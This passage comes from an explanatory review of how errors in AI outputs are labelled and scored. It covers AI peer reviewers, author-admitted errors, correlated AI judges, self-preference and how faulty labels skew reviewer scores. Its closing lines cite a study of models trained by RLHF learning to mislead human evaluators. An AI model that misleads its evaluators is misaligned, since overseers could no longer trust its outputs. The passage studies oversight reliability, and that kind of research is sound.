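Bianchi and colleagues kept to objective mistakes in their own field. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied all kinds of criticism of papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. They collected the journals' peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early versions as the journals' reviewers. The models could open the supplementary files and run the submitted code, but each could make at most five points.

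Kim and colleagues split every review into single criticisms, 2,960 in all. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging the criticisms of papers in their own subfields, in three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

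The scientists also picked the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of points that were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
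| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct points were significant. The five-point limit probably raised that share, because a reviewer limited to five points can leave out minor ones. The best human reviewers wrote much longer reviews and made about twice as many points that passed all three steps as GPT-5.2 did.

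About 26% of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these points correct, compared with 84% of the points that a human reviewer had also made. This is good evidence that AI reviewers notice real problems that the journals' reviewers didn't mention. But some of these problems may not be errors, because a correct point can be a request for another experiment or more detail, and a paper that lacks these may contain nothing false.

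Whether a point counts as correct can also depend on a field's customs. GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep such information internal and nobody expects them to publish it. In a clearer case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, and the expert pointed to the lines that describe the correction.

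Some verdicts had weaker support. One scientist accepted four AI criticisms of a paper but admitted they weren't an expert in the analysis being criticized. Some of the physicians' labels in Cecil and Freedman's study had the same weakness. At least some of the scientists also knew when they were judging an AI model, because their comments mention "the AI reviewer".

### How often two experts disagreed

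Two scientists independently judged the same 908 points from 27 of the papers. In 14.2% of cases, they disagreed about whether the point was correct. When both judged a point correct, they disagreed about its significance 40% of the time.

| Verdicts on correctness | Points |
|---|---|
| Both experts accepted the point | 743 |
| One accepted it and the other rejected it | 129 |
| Both rejected it | 36 |

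The experts rarely disagreed about correctness overall, but they often disagreed about rejections. If one expert accepted a point, the other did too 92% of the time, but if one rejected a point, the other agreed only 36% of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore low, at 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82, because one verdict is so much more common than the other. For a study that needs to know which reported errors are false, though, the 36% matters more than either coefficient, because a single expert's rejection is weak evidence that an AI report is wrong.

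### GPT-5.4 in place of the experts

Because the scientists' time was expensive, Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI model could do the same job. GPT-5.4 judged the same 908 points, with access to each paper's text, figures and code. On points where the two experts agreed, Kim and colleagues count 54 errors in GPT-5.4's judgments of correctness. It rejected 41 points that both experts had accepted and accepted 13 that both had rejected.

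GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 points that the experts had jointly rejected, or more than a third of the clearly wrong criticisms. It rejected about 6% of the clearly correct ones.

The true number of errors may also be higher than 54. GPT-5.4 agreed with the first expert on 82.0% of the points and with the second on 82.4%, which makes about 323 disagreements. On each of the 129 points that divided the experts, GPT-5.4 disagreed with exactly one of them. The remaining 194 disagreements must come from points on which it contradicted both experts. Each of those points counts as two disagreements, so there should be about 97 of them.

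Claude Opus 4.7 did better, agreeing with the first expert on 87.9% of the points, while the two experts agreed with each other on 85.8%. Kim and colleagues take such results as support for using AI models to score reviews. But a program that accepted every point without reading it would have agreed with an expert 89% of the time on average and caught none of the 36 incorrect points. When most points are correct, a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a judge can recognise the incorrect ones.

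Kim and colleagues read through GPT-5.4's errors and found that in most of its wrong rejections, it had dismissed a whole criticism because something in the paper answered part of it. In one case, a human reviewer asked the authors to consistently state the number of patients behind each analysis. GPT-5.4 rejected the criticism, writing that the paper usually gives the number. Both experts accepted the criticism because the reviewer's complaint was that the paper didn't always give it.

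When GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted a criticism, the criticism tended to use confident technical language. In one case, an AI reviewer claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible because the true amounts of different substances can't be worked out from their proportions alone. GPT-5.4 recognised this as a real problem in statistics and accepted the claim without checking whether it applied to the paper. The experts rejected the claim because the paper's method included a correction for that problem.

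Ten of the 13 wrongly accepted points came from AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 is too lenient with AI-written criticism and too strict with human-written criticism. The evidence that it is too strict with humans is weak. Humans wrote 29 of the 41 wrongly rejected points (71%), but they also wrote 63% of all points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 also judged all the points about a paper in one conversation, so early mistakes affected later judgments. After deciding that one reviewer had read the wrong paper, it rejected that reviewer's later points for nearly the same reason, including some clearly about the right paper. Judging each point in a separate conversation might prevent this. Using several models would not necessarily correct the other mistakes, because the models agreed with one another more than with the experts. GPT-5.4, Claude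 Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with one another about significance 85% to 89% of the time, but each agreed with a given expert only 54% to 65% of the time.

### Errors that the authors admitted

An author's admission of an error is another source of labels. Authors know their work better than anyone and usually have reasons to defend it, so an error they admit is very probably real. The admission also doesn't depend on what the AI model under test reports, so researchers can use it to test whether the model detects the error.

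Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used such admissions to build the benchmark SPOT. They collected preprints that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, and papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for anonymous comments on published research. They kept a PubPeer case only if the authors had acknowledged the mistake in a reply. Human annotators then checked that each error was visible in the paper itself.

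The resulting 83 papers contained 91 errors, of which 59 had led to errata (published corrections) and 32 to retractions. Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, 18 were cases of conflicting data and nine were of other kinds.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested, finding 21.1% of the errors, but its precision, the share of its reports that matched a listed error, was only 6.1%. SPOT counts every unlisted error as a false alarm, including real errors that the authors never acknowledged. If a model reported six real errors in a paper and the authors had acknowledged one of them, SPOT would put its precision at 17% instead of 100%.

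This assumption probably made little difference for the models of 2025. Experts checked reports by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few of the papers and found only one real error that was not on the list, a surface area given in the wrong unit. The assumption is much riskier for newer models. SPOT lists about one error per paper, whereas Bianchi and colleagues confirmed more than four per paper in their sample.

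Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report much higher detection rates on part of SPOT. Their tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and combines the results. They tested it on 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single reading, and the tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

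Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, but most of the difference may not reflect progress. The 21.1% covers the whole benchmark, including duplicated images, of which o3 found none. With four attempts per paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. Jayaram and colleagues also note that their grading was more lenient, because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

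Another drawback of public admissions is that a model can look them up. The tool's last stage uses Google search to check for invented references, and a search could turn up a retraction notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than the papers, so its training data may include some notices. For this reason, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) gave models no web access when they tested them on withdrawn papers in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*. Planted errors largely avoid the problem, as Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imitation*, although a model could still find the original paper and compare the two versions.

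Even when an author has admitted an error, someone has to decide whether a model's report describes that same error. Zhang and Abernethy had two AI models make this decision. Judging the same set of reports by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a match in 80.4% of the papers and o3 found one in 50.2%. In one case, the author had said the error was in equation 13, and the report described a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. Gemini judged it "extremely likely" that this was equation 13.

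### What never reaches an erratum

The most obvious gap in errata is errors that nobody has noticed, which OpenAI's set of detected bugs also left out. The detection rates on SPOT may therefore be higher than the rates for unnoticed errors.

Authors may also ignore or dispute a criticism. Son and colleagues found more than 25,000 papers on PubPeer with comments that pointed to a specific place in the paper. Most were too old for the benchmark, and from the rest they had to exclude every case in which the authors had not confirmed the mistake, even when the error seemed evident. Small errors are also missing, because few authors would publish a correction for a wrong cross-reference or a mislabeled table. Most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed were minor.

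Many errors that authors admit are useless as labels. Zhang and Abernethy started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Authors seemed to explain clearly what was wrong in only 2,190 of the withdrawal comments, and some wrote little more than that the paper contained "some mistakes". Zhang and Abernethy then removed duplicates and errors that a reader could not detect from the paper alone, such as a bug in the code, which left 1,225 papers.

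Authors might admit more errors if doing so did them less harm. Jayaram and colleagues offered their tool to people preparing papers for two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, who could fix an error before any reviewer saw it. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant error in their theoretical results, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, where papers are more mathematical, 11.6% of 124 authors said the same. One author described a simple bug that had "evaded us for months".

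These admissions cover errors that would never have appeared in an erratum because the authors corrected them before publication. But the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions and only 857 authors answered. Authors it had helped may have been more willing to reply. The authors also judged the tool's reports themselves, and only 56% of those at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

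## AI judges that label the errors of other AI models

Physicians, scientists and authors need a lot of time to judge the errors that an AI reports, so researchers often use another model as an AI judge, whose verdict serves directly as the label or score. An AI judge costs little and is not subject to fatigue, but its labels may not be independent of the model being tested.

### Three kinds of circular label

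Sometimes a judge is tested against labels it helped produce. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided the benchmark RewardBench 2 for this reason. Some of its labels come from models, such as the consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on whether an answer is factual. If both models accept a false statement, the benchmark labels it as true. It then marks a judge from the same model families correct for accepting the statement and marks a judge that notices the error wrong. Researchers would wrongly conclude that the first judge is more accurate.

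An AI judge can make the same mistakes as the tested model even if it had no part in making that model or its answers. When both overlook an error, the judge labels the answer correct, so the tested model seems more reliable than it is. The researchers also never learn which errors are missing from their data, and other models would probably overlook those errors too.

A person can also repeat a model's mistake, as some of the physicians in Cecil and Freedman's study may have done when they accepted GPT-5's objections. Researchers who test the model against these labels will overestimate its precision and believe that people confirmed that precision independently. Persuasion may also explain part of the gap between 6% and 24% in the CriticGPT study.

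### Planted errors and a panel of three judges

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, kept a clean copy of each, and made three more copies that usually contained four planted errors each, with 357 errors in total. The errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine learning papers.

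Planting an error is meant to guarantee that one exists at a known place. One altered copy had a 200-fold speedup "from about 13 hours to 6 minutes", where the original had 4 minutes. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and a 200-fold speedup would reduce that to 3.9 minutes, so anyone can confirm that 6 minutes is wrong.

Other edits are less convincing as errors. One paper used a "Schechter-like parametric model" from a cited work, and Claude deleted "Schechter-like". The sentence became vaguer but stayed true. A program checked that each edit changed the text and that the document still compiled, but not that the edit made anything false. A reviewer that does not object to the vaguer sentence is recorded as missing an error.

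There is little sign that models recognise errors more easily when they planted them themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine learning errors but not the astrophysics ones. With the most detailed instructions, it found 37% of the errors in astrophysics and 51% of those in machine learning. The other two models had larger increases between the same two fields, Claude Opus 4.7 from 53% to 72% and GPT-5.5 from 61% to 81%. The comparison is weak, though, because the two sets of errors differed in field as well as in who planted them.

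After planting an error, researchers still have to determine whether a review found it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review and a description of the planted errors to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and used the majority verdict. All three judges agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts. In doubtful cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper and decided alone.

About 1,425 verdicts (34.9%) were uncertain enough to need a second look from Claude. The judges had split on only about 265, so at least 1,160 of these verdicts had been unanimous. Claude reversed 2.7% of all verdicts. This low rate is weak evidence that the rest were right, because Claude Sonnet had already voted on the same cases.

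Planting errors helps even less with judging complaints about the clean copies, which can still contain errors that nobody planted. The judges' votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.93 when the judges could consult the description of a planted error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether a general complaint about a clean copy was justified.

Zubeldia and colleagues judged complaints about mathematics with a module of Skepthical, a reviewer they had built and were testing in the same benchmark. The module rejected 30% of the leading systems' mathematical complaints in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, while the panel rejected only 3% of general complaints. The models may be bad at spotting mathematical errors, or the module may be too quick to reject correct objections, in which case the other systems lose credit for them. Skepthical's own complaints come partly from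 the module that judges them, so its low rates of false complaints, 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, would be more convincing if an outside tool had judged the mathematical ones.

### What 93.5% agreement can mean

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

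The majority is wrong on 2.8% of items, so the panel is much better than any one judge. Now suppose that all three fail together on 8% of items. Each judge has another 2 points of error left, spread over the remaining 92% of items, which gives a chance of 0.02 / 0.92 = 0.0217 on each of those. If these other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on

0.08 + 0.92 × (3 × 0.0217² × 0.9783 + 0.0217³) ≈ 0.081,

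or 8.1% of items. Two extra judges have reduced the error rate by less than two points.

The next table adds a third panel, whose judges are much better and make independent mistakes.

| Panel of three | Each judge wrong | Unanimous | Majority wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% | 73% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All fail together on 8% of items | 10% | 94% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
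| Independent mistakes, better judges | 2.2% | 94% | 0.1% | about 0.001% |

The last two panels are unanimous equally often, although one is wrong more than 50 times as often as the other. The benchmark's 93.5% is consistent with either panel, so researchers have to compare the judges' verdicts with other evidence.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts for one astrophysics paper. One of them judged every review of the paper without knowing those verdicts or which system had written each review, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 verdicts. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the person had not. Those five make up about one in nine of the 46 detections the panel had accepted.

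Judges as good as those in the table's last row would average only about 0.2 wrong majorities in 132 verdicts. Five disagreements in the same direction suggest that the models share a tendency to be generous, unless the human judge was too strict. But all 132 verdicts concern the same 12 planted errors, so one or two ambiguous cases could explain most of the disagreement.

If the panel overcredits every reviewer equally, their ranking stays the same, but the size of a lead can depend on which judges are on the panel. Skepthical found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, 9.3 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. When the Gemini judge was removed and ties were counted as misses, its rate fell to 63.3% and its lead to 2.6 points.

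### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges give better marks to models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to thousands of exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers used to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

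The measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa but adjusts for the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options.

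All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%. Using a judge other than the tested model is therefore not enough to prevent favouritism. The study measured a correlation, though, and can't show that similarity causes the higher marks.

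Shared mistakes provide a simple explanation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, treated one model's answers as the key and scored other models against it. The judge then accepts a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake, and rejects a correct one whenever it was wrong itself. In this invented example, the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions:

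| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (accepted) | 550 | 760 |
| Both wrong, same answer (accepted) | 90 | 36 |
| Both wrong, different answers (rejected) | 60 | 24 |
| Only the tested model right (rejected) | 50 | 140 |
| Only the judge right (rejected) | 250 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 80% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by 10, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 16. In real data, Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An old judge would thus mark many of a new model's improvements as mistakes.

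Zubeldia and colleagues found no such favouritism in their panel. They compared how often each judge credited reviewers built on its own company's models with how often the other two judges credited those same reviewers. On average, the judge from the same company gave credit slightly less often, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. But these judges were given a description of each planted error and only had to look for it in the review, whereas those in the study by Goel and colleagues had to determine the right answer themselves. The test didn't cover complaints about clean copies, where favouritism would be more likely, and it can't detect a preference that all three judges share.

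### How often judges fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

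Newer models still share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 labeled pairs. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 98%, but it was right on only 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

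The correlation between the three judges' errors on the first set was 0.56. Researchers can translate such a correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For three judges and a correlation ρ of 0.56, the result is 1.4. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1 / ρ. Hossain and colleagues point out that it measures how much information the votes give about an average and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

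Kohli had nine AI judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and the panel slightly less accurate.

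People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings. But shared errors were still common on the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. On those items, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.7 independent judges.

Faulty reference labels can make judges look more alike than they are. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are also wrong. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

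They tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which hardly changed the correlation among ten smaller judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels affect their results much less than those of judges that are wrong on 8%. Errors in the benchmarks could therefore explain part of the apparent tendency of better models to fail together. To find out how large a part, researchers would need to recheck the items that all the best judges got wrong.

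*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But that figure doesn't identify which model is right on a given question, and if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

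### Forty agreements out of forty

Kwon (2026) openly acknowledges in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that a second model's agreement proves little. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran several AI review systems on them. A Qwen model then judged whether each reported problem was real. It rejected none of the 178 reports from one system.

A judge that accepts everything would produce the same result, so Kwon had a second model recheck 40 verdicts, and it agreed with all of them. Kwon calls this "not verification but a second model's agreement", because both models could have made the same mistakes.

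The sample is also small. If the two models disagreed on a share d of all verdicts, the chance of 40 agreements in a row would be (1 − d)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when d is about 7%, so the result is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 7% and is far too imprecise to support an error rate near zero. The 40 verdicts included only those reports from Kwon's own review systems that the Qwen model had accepted, so they didn't test whether it was right to reject other reports from those systems.

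A larger sample would lower the 7% upper bound on disagreement but would not rule out mistakes that both models make. If the models had agreed on all of 4,000 verdicts, the bound would be below 0.1%, but both could still have accepted the same 200 false reports.

### Errors that anyone can confirm

A model's mistakes matter much less when it supplies evidence that readers can check without trusting its judgment. They can divide 780 minutes by 200, examine the two graphs that disproved a published theorem in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, or watch a function open a file it should have blocked. It then doesn't matter whether a person, the tested model or the model most closely related to it first suspected the error.

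The best argument for using AI judges is that a newer model can find errors that earlier reviewers missed, as happened with FrontierMath's answer key, and people can then confirm those errors by calculation. This argument becomes stronger as models improve. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics by reading alone and 91% when it could also write and run Python scripts. A reader can rerun a script but must also check that it tests what the paper claims.

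AI judges are also affordable. Their verdicts on whether reviewers had found the planted errors cost at most five cents each, while Zubeldia and colleagues could not afford to have a person check more than one paper.

But confirming an AI's reports leaves one kind of circularity in place. Suppose a set of outputs contains 100 errors. A judge finds 60, and people prove every one of them. Nobody notices the other 40, so the outputs that contain them are labeled correct. Researchers then use these labels to test two models that each find 60 of the 100 errors:

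| Tested model | Finds among the 60 labeled errors | Finds among the 40 unlabeled errors | Measured detection rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the judge | 55 | 5 | 92% | 60% |
| Unlike the judge | 36 | 24 | 60% | 60% |

The comparison is badly wrong even though every labeled error is real. The second model's correct reports of 24 errors are also counted as false alarms. Even when proof backs every "error" label, a "no error" label can still be wrong because the judge missed an error.

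### Testing the remedies

A blind human sample that mixes flagged and unflagged items can reveal those missing errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' human check took this form for detections, covering both "found" and "not found" verdicts. It didn't cover complaints about clean copies, where the judges were least consistent.

Repeated judgments of the same few errors are not independent evidence, so spreading the sample over many papers would make it more informative. Kwon found this problem in one of the study's own results. Each review system had read the eight files three times. One system seemed significantly better than another when Kwon counted these readings as 24 independent tests (p = 0.017), but not when Kwon counted them as eight files (p = 0.0625).

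Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that limits how far an AI judge can reduce the need for human labels. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A study that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

People also make mistakes when labeling errors. Kwon's first scores came from a person, who recorded six verdicts on claims in four empty answers. A sample labeled by people is still useful because people who haven't seen the model's verdicts are likely to make different mistakes from the model.

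Using judges from different companies is easier than recruiting people, but it has done little to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were made by different companies.

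Judges of different ability were much less alike, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, openly available ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better without the small judges, at 93.3%. More independent judges help only if they are also accurate enough, and researchers need trusted labels to check their accuracy.

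Researchers can test the judge itself with planted items. Kwon mixed 206 invented reports with the real ones, and the Qwen model rejected all 206. These were too easy to reject because many referred to things that didn't exist in the code. Kwon then made 12 harder ones, changing one detail in a real report for each, such as a location or a number, and added 12 real reports. The judge rejected all 12 false reports, accepted 11 of the real ones and abstained on the other.

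Kwon had to build this test twice because the item numbers in the first version revealed which reports were false. In the second version, the judge rejected all 12 false reports, but with so few reports, its true rate of accepting false ones could still be as high as about 25%. Six of the 12 claimed that faulty code was fine, and the judge could have rejected those without reading the code. Based on the other six alone, the rate could be as high as about 50%.

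The same method could test whether the panel in the peer-review benchmark is too generous. Researchers would write reviews that discuss the right equation or paragraph but miss the planted error, then count how often the judges credit those reviews with finding it. The reviews would need to be as plausible as a real reviewer's near miss.

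## What faulty labels do to the measured skill of human reviewers

Missing labels distort the scores of human reviewers as much as those of AI models. When the labels improve, a reviewer's score can fall even if the reviewer performs no worse.

### A reviewer who seems to decline

Suppose a set of outputs contains 100 errors, 60 plain and 40 subtle. A reviewer catches 80% of the plain errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 48 + 4 = 52 errors in total, so the reviewer's true detection rate is 52%.

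The first labels come from ordinary readers and include only the obvious errors. A year later, a better AI critic finds 30 of the subtle errors, and people confirm them. The reviewer had caught three of those 30.

| Labels | Labeled errors | Found by the reviewer | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain errors only | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Plain errors and 30 subtle ones | 90 | 51 | 57% |
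| All errors | 100 | 52 | 52% |

If researchers test this reviewer once with each of the first two sets of labels, they will report a drop from 80% to 57%, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. The lower figure is closer to the reviewer's actual skill.

Precision moves in the opposite direction. Suppose the reviewer also made 12 mistaken reports, for a total of 64 reports. With the first labels, the four subtle errors also count as false alarms, and precision is 48 / 64, or 75%. With the later labels, it is 51 / 64, or 80%. A reviewer who had become more cautious could also show lower detection and higher precision, so these two numbers aren't enough to tell whether the reviewer or the labels changed.

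Incomplete labels can also reverse the ranking of two reviewers. A specialist who catches 65% of the plain errors and half of the subtle ones finds 59 of the 100 errors, more than the first reviewer's 52. But when only the plain errors are labeled, the specialist scores 65% and the first reviewer 80%.

Faulty labels do the most harm in research on aids to human review. Suppose an AI critic raises the first reviewer's detection of subtle errors from 10% to 50% and has no other effect. The true detection rate rises from 52% to 68%. But with the plain-only labels, the measured rate stays at 80% and the 16 additional correct reports count as false alarms, so researchers would conclude that the critic only wastes the reviewer's time.

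Labels for errors that don't exist can make reviewers seem less skilled than they are. If people had also accepted 20 false reports from the critic, a reviewer who rightly ignored all 20 would score 51 / 110, or 46%, which is below the true rate.

### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest remedy is to rescore the old sessions with the new labels. In the example, both sessions then give 57%. Researchers can do this only if they kept the reviewers' reports, including where each supposed error was and why the reviewer thought it was an error. A verdict of "bad" alone doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed the newly labeled error.

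Rescoring doesn't help if the outputs have changed as well. If a newer model's outputs contain 30 plain errors and 70 subtle ones, the same reviewer will find 24 of the plain errors and 7 of the subtle ones, or 31% overall. More errors now get past the reviewer, whose skill hasn't changed. Researchers can distinguish harder outputs from a drop in skill by keeping a fixed set of items and testing reviewers on it alongside the new outputs. If scores fall only on the new outputs, those outputs are probably harder. Reviewers may remember items they have already seen, so researchers need either new reviewers of the same kind or enough items to show each person different ones.

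Reporting plain and subtle errors separately also helps. The reviewer's rates are 80% for plain errors and 10% for subtle ones whether the labels include 30 of the subtle errors or all 40. But researchers must classify the errors without using the results of the reviewer they are testing. They can use a separate group of ordinary reviewers instead. If "subtle" meant that the tested reviewer had missed the error, that reviewer's score on subtle errors would always be zero. There also have to be enough subtle errors to estimate the rate well, because finding three of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

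### One set of ratings, five versions of the truth

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured the same reviewers against several sets of labels. Their AI system rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated the videos on their own. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each rating, and could revise their own.

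The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with ones at least two points higher or lower. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement as 1 or 2 out of 5. The share caught rose with the size of the error, from 29% at two points off to 41% at three and 55% at four. The experts also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI ratings that were correct to within a point.

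These figures cover 26 planted errors. The researchers screened out another eight because expert consensus on them was unclear or because they required knowledge from outside the video. Experts would probably have had more trouble with such errors, so 44% may be too high for errors in general.

To measure whether the AI helped the experts rate the videos, Dong and colleagues needed a correct rating for each quality of each video. One researcher chose these ratings after reading the experts' first ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues then repeated the analysis with four other rules for choosing the correct ratings, all of which used only the experts' first ratings.

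| Rule for the correct rating | Experts' average error alone | Average error after seeing the AI's rating | Improvement | Separation of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by one researcher | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Most common rating | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

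The last column gives the probability that a planted error received less agreement than a correct AI rating. It hardly changes from rule to rule, because the researchers knew which ratings they had altered and the rule mainly affects which unaltered ratings count as correct. Dong and colleagues don't give the 44% separately for each rule, but that figure should be about as stable for the same reason.

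The improvement, however, is nearly three times as large under one rule as under another. The researcher who decided on the correct ratings had read the AI's comments and may have been swayed by them, which would make experts who were also swayed seem more accurate. The other four rules, which use only the experts' ratings, have the opposite weakness, because they can't credit an expert for correcting a mistake that most of the experts had made. In a video about cell division, for example, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, so under these four rules an expert persuaded by the AI would have moved away from the "correct" rating.

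Some of the improvement may also come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without the AI.

The choice of rule had an even larger effect on a comparison of two AI models. The system normally ran on Gemini, whose comments the researcher had read. Against the researcher's ratings, the system's average error was 0.55 with Gemini and 1.00 with a GPT model. Against the mean of the experts' ratings, excluding the highest and lowest, the errors were 0.85 and 0.87, so nearly all of Gemini's lead disappeared when the labels no longer depended on its comments.

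### When the errors themselves become harder to see

A reviewer's detection rate can also fall when the labels stay the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

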